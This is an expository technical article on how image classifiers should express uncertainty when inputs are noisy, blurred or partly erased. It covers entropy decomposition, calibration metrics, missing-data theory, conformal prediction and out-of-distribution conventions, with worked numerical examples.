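# Uncertainty estimates for corrupted and partly erased images

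## What do uncertainty scores measure, and what is a corrupted input?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which have many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are tuned by training on labelled examples. For each picture, the network outputs a probability for every class. An uncertainty score reduces those probabilities to one number that indicates how far to trust the answer. A hospital might use this score to decide which scans a radiologist should read again. A good score is often most important for damaged pictures, such as those taken with a noisy sensor, a muddy lens, or something blocking the object.

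In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball and recorded the classifier's output at every position. The top label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. Zeiler and Fergus were testing whether the network located the object or relied on its surroundings, so they did not examine how uncertain it should have been.

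The answer depends on whether we treat the covered photograph as an ordinary picture of a dog with some information missing or as an unfamiliar kind of picture. In the first case, the visible fur and body still rule out most classes, and a good classifier would spread its probability over the classes that remain. In the second, there is little reason to expect sensible probabilities, because photographs in the training set rarely contain flat grey squares. Missing information produces aleatoric uncertainty, which is doubt that remains however well the network is trained, because the input does not determine the label. Unfamiliarity produces epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about which model is right, and more training data could reduce it.

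### Confidence and predictive entropy

Write $p_1, \dots, p_K$ for the probabilities that a network gives to $K$ classes. Its confidence is the largest of them. Its predictive entropy is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k ,$$

measured in bits. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\log_2 K$, when every class has the same share. That maximum is 1 bit for two classes, 3.32 bits for ten digits and just under 10 bits for a thousand object classes.

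Confidence does not depend on how the rest of the probability is spread. Suppose a network gives a damaged digit a probability of 0.5 of being a 4 and 0.5 of being a 9. Confidence is 0.5 and entropy is 1 bit. If the network instead gives 0.5 to the 4 and divides the other half evenly among the nine remaining digits, confidence is still 0.5, but entropy is 2.58 bits. Erasure can easily produce both patterns, so the choice between the two scores can matter more for erased images than for clean ones.

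Neither score shows why the probability is spread out. A network might assign 0.5 to each of two classes because the picture is ambiguous, or because its training did not determine how to classify similar pictures.

### Splitting the entropy

To separate those causes, researchers use more than one model. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights $w$ in place of a single setting. The distribution is called the posterior, and it indicates how plausible each setting is given the training data $D$. Averaging the predictions of all settings, each weighted by its posterior probability, gives the Bayesian model average, $p(y \mid x, D)$. The entropy of that average then splits exactly into two terms, which Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, describe as the current standard:

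$$\underbrace{H\big[p(y \mid x, D)\big]}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H[p(y \mid x, w)]\big]}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I(y ; w \mid x, D)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

Mutual information measures how much the models disagree. It is the entropy of the models' averaged probabilities minus the average of their individual entropies. It is never negative, because averaging different predictions can only flatten them.

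Two models and two classes are enough to see how this works. A model that predicts (0.9, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

| Model A | Model B | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

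Whether the two models contradict each other or both give even odds, the averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5) and the predictive entropy is 1 bit. The two cases differ only in how that entropy is split.

The disagreement score comes from work on active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label next. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, looked for inputs on which the averaged prediction is uncertain while individual settings of the parameters are confident. Total entropy is a poor guide for this purpose, since it keeps selecting examples that are noisy in themselves, and labelling those teaches the model little. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, attached the now usual names,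 aleatoric for the expected entropy and epistemic for the mutual information. More data would typically narrow the posterior, and with it the disagreement. (Critics object to reading the terms this way, and the formula itself guarantees only that they add up.)

If the picture of the covered Pomeranian is familiar but incomplete, every model should give roughly the same spread of probabilities, with high expected entropy and little mutual information. If the picture is unfamiliar, the models should make conflicting predictions, and mutual information should rise.

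Nobody can average over all settings of a large network's weights, so in practice the average runs over a handful of samples. The common ways to get them differ a good deal in cost:

- Markov chain Monte Carlo methods draw weight settings from the posterior by a long random walk. They come closest to the Bayesian ideal and are expensive.
- Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. Leaving it on at test time and running the same image through several times gives several different predictions.
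- A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, each trained separately from its own random starting weights.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, used ensembles of ten networks and found that five gave most of the benefit. They class ensembles as a non-Bayesian method, while Schweighofer and colleagues treat them as an approximation to the Bayesian average. The formula applies either way. Mutual information among $M$ equally weighted models cannot exceed $\log_2 M$ bits, so the measured disagreement in an ensemble of five is at most 2.32 bits, however strange the image.

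### How researchers judge a score

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its rate of correct answers, so that among images with confidence 0.8 about 80% of the predictions are right. Expected calibration error summarises the mismatch. It sorts test images into $S$ buckets by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bucket $B_s$ by its share of the $N$ images:

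$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s)\big|$$

A low calibration error does not make the confidences useful. As Ovadia and colleagues point out, a classifier that ignores the image and always outputs the overall class frequencies has perfect calibration. The same problem can arise less obviously with damaged images. Suppose half the images in a test set of digits are clean and half are completely blank. A network classifies every clean digit and one blank in ten correctly, and outputs a confidence of 0.55 for everything. Its overall accuracy is 55%, so its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is far too low on every clean image and far too high on every blank. If the share of blanks changes, the calibration error is no longer zero, even though the network is the same.

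Two other measures penalise this. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the true class, 0 for the rest). The negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Lower is better for both, and both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities.

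AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of another, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. What AUROC tests depends on which groups the researcher compares. Comparing damaged images with clean ones tests whether the score detects damage, while comparing wrongly classified images with correctly classified ones tests whether it detects errors, which is called failure detection. If a grey square covers an empty corner of a photograph and the classifier still gets the image right, a score that reacts to the square helps in finding damage but hurts in finding errors. Halving every score leaves AUROC unchanged, so it does not measure calibration.

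Conformal prediction replaces the single number with a set of labels. The researcher takes $n$ labelled images that the network did not train on and computes a score for each, such as one minus the probability the network gives the true class. For 90% coverage, the researcher sorts the scores and uses the one at rank $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up, as a threshold. The set for a new image contains every class whose score is at or below that threshold, so it tends to be larger when the network is less certain. The set contains the true label at least 90% of the time on average, provided the new image comes from the same source as the $n$ earlier ones. This guarantee no longer holds if the earlier images were all clean and the new one is partly erased.

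### Corruption models

We need to define "damaged" before we can say what the correct value of an uncertainty score is. A corruption model is the rule that turns a clean image $x$ into a damaged one $\tilde{x}$. It is usually written as a conditional distribution, $q(\tilde{x} \mid x)$, which assigns a probability to each damaged version of a given clean image. *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013) uses this form to train networks that recover clean data. Each training step draws a clean example, draws a damaged version of it from the conditional distribution, and trains the network to predict the clean example from the damaged one. Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson (2026), in *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems*, define corruption much more broadly, including changes to the loss or the model class. The conditional distribution on images is a small part of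 their theory, but it is enough here.

The same distribution can also express how often damage happens. If a fraction $\pi$ of images suffer it, then $q$ leaves the image alone with probability $1-\pi$ and otherwise applies the damaging rule. The damage itself falls roughly into these kinds:

- Noise perturbs pixel values at random, for example $\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a fresh random number for each pixel. Every pixel becomes less reliable, but most still carry some information.
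- Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Fine detail goes first and the overall layout survives. If the weights are known and there is little noise, software can often recover part of the detail.
- Erasure removes all information from some pixels and leaves the others untouched.

Erasure needs two more ingredients, a mask and a fill. The mask $m$ records which pixels are gone, with $m_i = 1$ for an erased pixel and $m_i = 0$ for an intact one. The fill $f$ supplies the values written into the gap. Then

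$$\tilde{x}_i = (1 - m_i)\,x_i + m_i\,f_i .$$

The shape of the mask matters as well as its size. Older work often uses masking noise, which sets each pixel to zero independently with a fixed probability. *Scheduled denoising autoencoders* (2014) explains that a network can repair a few missing pixels from nearby ones, while heavy masking forces it to use distant regions. A solid square also forces the network to use distant regions, even when it covers little of the image, because the pixels in its middle have no intact neighbours.

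There is no standard fill for erased pixels. Zeiler and Fergus used grey. Zhou and colleagues used random pixel values, in a variant that is among the methods in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016). A fill chosen without looking at the pixels it covers carries no information about them, but it strongly affects whether the gap is visible. A grey square is easy to spot in a photograph, while a black square on a white-on-black handwritten digit may leave no trace because the background is also black. An experimenter can show the network where the gap is by giving it the mask as a second input, but ordinary classifiers don't accept one.

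### Covariate shift and semantic shift

A test image is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a distribution other than the training one, though researchers disagree on whether corrupted pictures of known classes should count. Semantic shift occurs when test images include classes that were absent from training, such as when a network that sorts cats from dogs receives a picture of an ostrich. Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same.

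Ovadia and colleagues classify corrupted test images as covariate shift because the true label is still one of the known classes. This is the usual convention and mostly harmless, but erasure can break the strict definition, which requires the probability of the label given the picture to stay the same. For example, erasing the left-hand strokes of a handwritten 8 with black leaves a picture that resembles a 3. Among clean digits, such a picture is almost certainly a 3, but in a collection with many erased images, some of these pictures are 8s, so the probability of the label given the picture has changed. The problem hardly arises with a grey fill, because no clean digit looks like the damaged one and so the clean data don't determine a label probability that could change.

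Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, define covariate shift in terms of image frequencies. They split a picture into a blurred version, which holds the coarse content, and the fine detail left over. Under covariate shift, the coarse content keeps its distribution but the relation between detail and content changes. Under semantic shift, the distribution of the coarse content changes but the relation stays the same. This definition suits sensor noise well. A large erased square seems to fit neither category, since it alters the coarse content and removes the detail inside it.

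### The standard test sets

Most of what researchers know about uncertainty on damaged images comes from a few public collections. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C by corrupting the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection with a thousand object classes. They also supplied CIFAR-10-C, a similar collection of small photographs in ten classes. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) corrupted images from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits.

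| Test set | Corruption types | Severity levels | Closest to an erased region |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10-C | 15: noise, blur, weather, digital effects | 5 | None in the main list; spatter among four extra types |
| MNIST-C | 15: noise, blur, brightness, fog, geometric changes, drawn overlays and others | 1 | Spatter, which hides small areas under splotches |

None of the main lists blanks out a block of the image. In ImageNet-C, snow and frost hide parts of the scene behind texture, and impulse noise erases only scattered single pixels. Spatter, which imitates rain or mud on a lens, comes closest, but Hendrycks and Dietterich put it in a supplementary set meant for tuning models before testing. MNIST-C includes spatter in its main list and adds a stripe, but the stripe only inverts pixel values, so it erases nothing. The spatter in MNIST-C is also mild. A simple network that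 Mu and Gilmer trained on clean digits scored 99.2% on clean test images and 97.8% on images with spatter, compared with 56.3% when the digit was moved.

That last figure shows that accuracy can fall without a loss of information. A shifted digit is as readable as before, but the network fails because it is unfamiliar with shifted digits. After further training on them, the same network reached 99.1% accuracy on shifted digits. Training on other kinds of damage helped much less. When Mu and Gilmer trained on 30 of their 31 candidate corruptions and tested on the one left out, average accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%.

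These collections also have an assumption built in about what the right answer is. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\,(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big],$$

the chance that the classifier $f$ still gives the original label $y$ after a corruption $c$, averaged over corruptions. In principle the average follows how often each corruption occurs in the world. In practice their summary score gives all 15 types equal weight, after dividing each error rate by that of AlexNet, an older network. The label stays $y$ throughout, so the corruption counts as label-preserving and a spread of probabilities over several classes earns no credit of its own. Mu and Gilmer made this an explicit requirement: they inspected the damaged digits to make sure a person could still read them. ImageNet-C is less strict, and its harshest settings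 may well leave some objects unrecognisable.

This is reasonable for measuring accuracy, which was both teams' aim. For uncertainty, it means that when a network is uncertain about an MNIST-C image, a person could nearly always label that image easily. The images rarely lose the evidence for their label. (*RECAP* (2026) uses "MNIST-C" for a different collection, which applies ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types and five severities to digits, so results under that name are not always comparable.) Anyone who wants to test large erased regions has to make the images and choose the mask, the fill and the share of damaged images.

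## How unsure should a classifier be when part of an image is erased?

Probability theory gives one correct level of uncertainty for any given mask, fill and share of damaged images. Real networks only approximate this level, but it is the standard for judging their scores. In small examples, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to calculate it.

### Averaging over the hidden pixels

Split a clean image into the pixels that stay visible, $v$, and the pixels that the mask hides, $h$. Suppose for now that the classifier can tell where the gap is, and that the gap's position has nothing to do with the picture. Each way of completing the gap is a possible original image, and a perfect classifier for clean images would give that original the label probabilities $p(y \mid v, h)$. The visible pixels make some completions more likely than others, with probability $p(h \mid v)$. The correct prediction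 weights each completion accordingly and adds them up:

$$p(y \mid v) = \int p(y \mid v, h)\; p(h \mid v)\; dh .$$

Khosravi, Liang and colleagues call this average the expected prediction in *What to Expect of Classifiers?* (2019). For the photograph of the Pomeranian with its face covered, nearly every plausible completion has some dog's face in the gap, so the average should spread over the fluffy breeds, and all of this uncertainty is aleatoric.

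Kachuee, Karkkainen and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Imputation and Stochastic Prediction*, approximate the integral for images with missing regions. One network generates many plausible completions, a second classifies each one, and the prediction is the average of the second network's outputs.

A faster method is to fill each hidden pixel with its mean value and classify the image once. This gives a different answer, because a classifier's output is not a linear function of the pixels. Logistic regression, for example, is a two-class model that adds up weighted pixel values into a score $z$ and outputs $1/(1+e^{-z})$ as the probability of the first class. Suppose the gap hides a stroke that is present in half of all matching images, and that $z$ is 6 with the stroke and 0 without it. The two outputs are 0.998 and 0.5, so the correct prediction is their average, 0.75, with an entropy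 of 0.81 bits. With mean filling, the stroke appears at half strength, which gives $z = 3$, an output of 0.95 and an entropy of only 0.28 bits. Khosravi and colleagues show that, for logistic regression with independent features, mean filling overstates a class's probability whenever every completion favours that class.

Filling in each missing pixel with its mean given the visible pixels helps, but some error remains. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, prove that feeding such conditional means to the best predictor for clean data is generally not optimal, with linear functions among the few exceptions. The error depends on how sharply the output curves as the hidden values change, and on how much those values vary once the visible ones are known. It is small if either is small. Scattered missing pixels vary less given the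 visible ones, so they do less harm than a large erased square.

Using the single most likely completion is also unsafe. In *Tensorial Mixture Models* (2016), Sharir, Cohen and colleagues construct a case where this nearly halves the accuracy. In essence, there are three almost equally common situations: a hidden pixel is off and the class is A, the pixel is on and the class is A, or the pixel is on and the class is B. The third is very slightly more common than the others. The pixel is on about two thirds of the time, so the most likely completion turns it on. Among images with the pixel on, B is slightly more common than A, so the classifier answers B and is right about a third of the time. Averaging over both completions gives A, which is right about two thirds of the time.

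### A 7 without its top bar

Suppose an image collection contains equal numbers of 1s and 7s, drawn in white on black, and the two digits are identical below the 7's top bar. A fault erases the top strip from a fraction $e$ of the images, regardless of the digit.

If the fault fills the strip with grey, the erasure is visible. The rest of the image fits both digits equally well, so the correct prediction is 50/50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. This holds for any $e$.

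If the fault fills the strip with black, an erased 7 looks exactly like a 1. All the 1s look like this, whether or not the fault hit them, and so do a fraction $e$ of the 7s. The probability that such an image is really a 7 is

$$p(7 \mid \text{looks like a 1}) = \frac{\tfrac12 e}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 e} = \frac{e}{1+e} .$$

| Share of images erased, $e$ | Chance of a 7 | Correct entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
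| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 |

A model trained only on clean images has learned the first row, so it outputs "1" with near certainty, which is correct for its training data. At $e = 0.1$, it misclassifies about one in eleven of the images that look like a 1, but it is just as confident.

The choice of test images matters here too. Suppose an experimenter tests only on images with an erased strip, as is common. Half of them are 7s, so the clean-trained model is wrong half the time at almost full confidence. Even the ideal classifier for $e = 0.1$ looks overconfident on this test, since it gives "1" a probability of 91% and is right 50% of the time. It is calibrated for the stream of images it was built for, which has a different mix of images from this test.

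An erased 7 and an intact 1 are the same array of numbers, so no score computed from the image alone can distinguish them, including the disagreement in an ensemble. The extra information has to come from outside the image, either as a mask or as knowledge of $e$.

Le Morvan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a sufficiently powerful learner trained on filled-in data reaches the optimal prediction for almost any fill rule. Their proof relies on recovering the missing positions from the filled-in values. This is possible because they assume that inputs vary continuously, so an intact value almost never equals the fill. A black fill on a digit's black background breaks that assumption, so the theorem does not cover this example. A network trained on such images can learn to answer 9%, but not the 50/50 it could have given if the gap were visible.

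### When the mask is evidence

So far the fault has hit both digits equally often. Suppose instead that the fill is grey and the fault hits 20% of 7s but only 5% of 1s, perhaps because bright pixels near the top edge trigger it. Now the grey strip is itself evidence for a 7. Of the images that have one, $0.20/(0.20+0.05) = 80\%$ are 7s, and the correct entropy is 0.72 bits. Sharir and colleagues give the general rule, which in the notation used here is

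$$p(y \mid v, m) \;\propto\; p(y \mid v)\; p(m \mid v, y) .$$

The first factor is the average over completions. The second is the probability of this mask, given the visible pixels and the class. If that probability is the same for every class, the second factor cancels and the mask adds no information about the class.

Statisticians divide missing data into three types, in a scheme that goes back to Donald Rubin in 1976:

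- Data are missing completely at random if the mask is independent of the image. A speck of dust on the sensor does this, as does an experimenter who places squares with a random number generator.
- Data are missing at random if the mask depends only on pixels that remain visible. An example is software that finds a hospital's logo on a scan and blanks the box underneath, where the patient's name goes. (The term is confusing, because such a mask can be entirely predictable.)
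- Data are missing not at random if the mask depends on what it hides. A privacy filter that covers faces works this way, and so does a sensor that loses detail wherever the scene is too bright.

For the first two types, the mask factor cancels, provided that the label doesn't affect the mask except through the image. A clinic that covers part of a scan only after diagnosing a tumour would violate this condition. When the condition holds, the correct prediction for an image with a visible gap depends only on what clean images look like, not on how often erasure happens or which shapes are common.

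All of this theory assumes that the classifier knows which values are missing. In the black-fill example, the data are missing completely at random, the most benign type, but the right answer still depends on $e$. So knowing that a corruption is random isn't enough, and it matters at least as much whether the classifier can tell which values are missing.

The third type is easy to create by accident. In one experiment, Sharir and colleagues blacked out only the non-black pixels of handwritten digits, and they point out that ignoring the mask is then no longer guaranteed to be optimal. The shape of the hole can also give the class away. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found this in a standard test of explanation methods, where researchers delete the pixels that an explanation marks as important, retrain the classifier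 and measure the drop in accuracy. They describe a task in which the class is whether an object is on the left or the right. Deleting the object leaves a hole on the same side, so the retrained classifier can read the answer from the hole. They split the class information in the filled image $\tilde{x}$ into three terms:

$$I(\tilde{x}; y) = I(\tilde{x}; y \mid m) + I(m; y) - I(m; y \mid \tilde{x}) .$$

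The first term is the information the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, and the second is the information the mask provides by itself. The third is the information the mask would still add once the filled image is known. If the fill value never occurs in intact images, the filled image shows exactly where the mask is, so the third term is zero and the mask's information counts in full.

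*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports the same effect on photographs with the object cut out along its outline. For classes with a distinctive shape, such as sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy fell much less with a black or grey fill than with a masking method that relies less on the outline. A network may therefore be right to stay confident when every pixel of the object is erased, because the shape of the hole can still identify it.

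### Does hiding more always add doubt?

Erasing part of an image raises the correct entropy on average, but can lower it for a single image. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and an image contains two cues, such as the shape of an ear and the colour of a coat. Each cue points to the true class 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The cues agree in $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of images, and the class they agree on is then right with probability $0.81/0.82$, or 98.8%. In the other 18% they conflict, and the correct prediction is 50/50. If one cue is erased, the correct prediction is always 90/10, which is less certain than when the cues agree but more certain than when they conflict.

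| Image | Share | Entropy with both cues | Entropy after erasing one | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues agree | 82% | 0.10 | 0.47 | +0.37 |
| Cues conflict | 18% | 1.00 | 0.47 | −0.53 |
| Average over all images | | 0.26 | 0.47 | +0.21 |

When the cues conflict, erasing one of them cuts the correct entropy by more than half. The classifier should become more confident despite losing evidence, because the conflicting cue is gone. A drop in a network's entropy on a particular erased photograph is therefore not necessarily a mistake. A drop averaged over a large random sample does suggest one, because information theory guarantees that the average correct entropy cannot fall, provided again that the label doesn't affect the mask except through the image.

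Zaffran, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates*, work out when uncertainty grows as more of the input is missing. They study the prediction of a number from incomplete inputs and measure uncertainty by variance. Their analysis also applies to two-class problems if the label is coded as 0 or 1. In the example above, the average variance is 0.055 with both cues and 0.09 with one.

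The main result compares nested masks, where one mask hides everything the other hides and possibly more. If data are missing completely at random, and the label doesn't depend on the mask once the full input is known, then the average variance under the larger mask is at least as high as under the smaller. Masks that are not nested have no guaranteed order, because a small square over a Pomeranian's face can remove more information than a large one over the lawn.

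Whether hiding part of an individual input can reduce uncertainty depends on the model. It cannot if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution and the response is a linear function of them plus noise of constant size. Zaffran and colleagues give a model in which it can, with a single input $X$ and noise in the response that grows with the size of $X$. With the settings they plot, the response has a variance of 7.5 when $X$ is hidden and 1.5 on average when $X$ is visible. But for roughly one input in forty, $X$ is so extreme that the response is more uncertain when $X$ is visible than when it is hidden.

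They prove a similar result for prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the answer with a set probability. Under the same two assumptions, the shortest valid intervals get longer on average as the mask grows. If the intervals for the smaller mask were longer on average, a forecaster could ignore the extra values and use the larger mask's shorter intervals instead.

This gives another argument against mean filling. In a linear model, filling gaps with means can still lead to the best single-number prediction, but it fails for intervals. Zaffran and colleagues show that if a linear model of the interval's endpoints is given only data filled without bias, its intervals have the same expected length for every mask, because the filled-in data look equally complete whether one value was missing or twenty. They suggest giving the model the mask as an additional input.

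### The cost of an exact answer

Even if pixels could only be black or white, a gap of ten by ten pixels would have $2^{100}$ completions, or about $10^{30}$. Some models allow shortcuts that avoid listing them all, but fewer do than one might expect. Khosravi and colleagues prove that computing the expected prediction is NP-hard for logistic regression when the inputs follow a naive Bayes distribution, in which features are independent within each class. An NP-hard problem has no known algorithm that stays fast on all large cases. This result is surprising because both models are among the simplest in use, and each is fast to evaluate on its own.

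Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) give a stronger result in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*. They study SHAP, a popular way of crediting a prediction to individual features, which requires the same kind of average over missing values. For logistic regression, computing this average is #P-hard even if all the features are independent. #P-hard problems are at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical puzzle, whereas NP-hard problems are at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists.

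These proofs concern exact answers in the worst case, and an approximate answer can take much less computation. Averaging the classifier's output over $N$ random completions gives a standard error of at most $0.5/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.05 for a hundred completions, however large the erased region is. Completions are also easy to sample when the features are independent or follow a naive Bayes model. Sampling is difficult for photographs because nobody knows the true $p(h \mid v)$, and a generator that produces typical completions too often will make the average too confident.

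The classifier itself can't supply this distribution. Khosravi and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no features and two naive Bayes distributions that lead to the same logistic regression on complete inputs. When the second feature is present and the first is hidden, the correct probability of the positive class is 47% under one distribution and 35% under the other. The correct predictions on erased images could therefore differ between two networks that agree on every clean image, if the networks were meant for different collections.

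One way to avoid this difficulty is to choose a model for which the average over completions is easy to compute. Khosravi and colleagues take a trained logistic regression and search for the naive Bayes distribution that matches it on complete inputs and best fits the data. On five datasets, including handwritten digits, this method estimated the class probabilities better than common ways of filling in missing values. Sharir and colleagues use models that average over all completions in one pass through the network. These models classified digits with missing pixels or rectangles more accurately than networks that worked on filled-in images. Both approaches are somewhat less flexible than ordinary networks, so most later work trains ordinary networks to approximate the average.

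### Guaranteed coverage for every mask

If the exact posterior can't be obtained, a weaker goal is a conformal prediction set with 90% coverage. The usual guarantee is only an average over all images, so high coverage on intact images can offset poor coverage on images with large erased regions. It would be better to have 90% coverage for each mask separately.

Zaffran and colleagues prove that this is impossible in a useful form without assumptions about the data. Let $1-\alpha$ be the required coverage, $n$ the number of labelled examples and $P(m)$ the probability of mask $m$. If a method guarantees coverage for every mask and every data distribution, then under mask $m$ each possible label must be in the set with probability at least

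$$1 - \alpha - P(m)\sqrt{n+1} .$$

Suppose one MNIST image in ten has a randomly placed square of ten by ten pixels erased. The images are 28 pixels wide and high, so the square has 361 possible positions, and each mask has a probability of about 0.00028. With 10,000 labelled images and 90% coverage, the bound is about 0.87. The prediction set must then contain at least 8.7 of the ten digits on average, even if the visible pixels make the digit obvious. The proof compares the data distribution with a second one that is identical except that images with this one mask have arbitrary labels. Because the mask is rare, the labelled images hardly distinguish the two distributions, so the method must reach 90% coverage under both.

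The bound still holds if the method only has to work when data are missing completely at random, and a very similar one holds if it only has to work when the mask adds no information about the label beyond what is in the full image. Useful sets become possible when both assumptions are made together. In that case, Zaffran and colleagues take the pixels missing from the test image, erase the same pixels from the labelled images, and compute the conformal threshold from the results. With 10,000 clean labelled images, this gives 10,000 examples with the same mask as the test image. If the labelled images already have gaps, the method can either discard those whose gaps extend beyond the test mask, which may leave few, or keep them all, which gives larger sets and a weaker guarantee.

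In simulations, this procedure kept its coverage for each mask even when the mask depended on the hidden values. It failed when the mask directly gave information about the response, unless the filled-in values were accurate enough. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) similarly assumes in its proof that data are missing completely at random, but its method also worked in simulations of all three types of missing data.

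Two later methods relax the assumptions. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) covers every type of missingness by reweighting the labelled examples to resemble those with the test mask. The weights are ratios of probability densities that have to be estimated, and a rare mask provides little data for estimating them, so rare masks remain partly a problem. *Beyond Imputation* (Fan, Vo and colleagues, 2026) guarantees coverage for masks that occur among the labelled examples and proves an approximate guarantee, with an error term, for all other masks. Its experiments use tables of numbers. For images, the approximate guarantee would usually apply, because most masks never occur twice.

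## Does a corrupted image belong to the training distribution or outside it?

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag erased images as out-of-distribution (OOD), so the same flag can count as correct in one study and as a mistake in another. Even a classifier that gave the correct probabilities for every erased image would not settle the question. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) sorts earlier work on covariate shift into three groups: studies that treat all shifted images as in-distribution, studies that treat them all as OOD, and more recent studies that treat some as in-distribution and others as OOD.

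### The competing conventions

The broadest convention is shift detection, in which any image from a changed distribution is OOD, whatever its class. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, took this view of pictures that show a known class in an unfamiliar form, such as a sketch. They argue that one yes-or-no variable, whether the image comes from the training distribution, is enough both for rejecting new classes and for rejecting doubtful predictions on known ones. An ordinary classifier leaves this variable out, because it assumes that every image is in-distribution:

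$$p(y \mid \text{in}, x) = \frac{p(y, \text{in} \mid x)}{p(\text{in} \mid x)} .$$

In their example, an image has a 10% chance of being in-distribution, and a 9% chance of being in-distribution and belonging to the most likely class. The classifier's output is conditional on the image being in-distribution, so it is 0.09/0.1, or 90%. A confidence of 9% is more sensible for an unfamiliar object, but it can be far too low for a partly erased photograph of a dog, which may still show a dog even if it is outside the training distribution.

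Anthony, Liang and colleagues make a more recent case for shift detection in medicine in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026). They pasted squares covering 1% of the image onto chest X-rays and counted all the altered X-rays as OOD, though they meant the squares as a diagnostic tool, not a realistic fault. Their realistic cases include photographs of skin lesions with ink marks. A classifier trained on photographs without ink lost 20 percentage points of accuracy when the ink was purple and 9 when it was black. They argue that some shifts hide or remove the cues a clinical decision needs, and that a model shouldn't be expected to generalise to those shifts.

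Full-spectrum detection, by contrast, counts corrupted images of known classes as in-distribution. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) introduced it in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, arguing that the main goal of machine learning is to generalise beyond the training data, so a benchmark shouldn't reward a detector for rejecting a known class in a new form. In one of their tests, the training data are chest X-rays from a single source, and X-rays from other hospitals count as in-distribution. In another, the corrupted photographs of CIFAR-10-C count as in-distribution. This fits the more common usage, since most work takes "distribution" to mean the distribution of labels, so that only new classes are OOD, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

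Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) adopted the convention for a large public benchmark, *OpenOOD v1.5*, and gave two reasons against flagging a shifted image of a known class. The first is that a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurry dog something new. The second is that a system usually withholds or discounts its answer when it flags an image, so needless flags waste the classifier's ability to handle damaged images. Both reasons are convincing for a blurry dog but weaker when the erased region contained everything that identified the dog, because then a person could not name the class either.

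How often that happens depends on how fine the classes are. If a Pomeranian's face is covered, a classifier that sorts dogs from vehicles should still have no trouble with it, but one that sorts dog breeds might have lost most of the evidence it needs. It can also be unclear what counts as a "known class". In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) ask whether a cat is OOD for a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles, since the classifier may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles.

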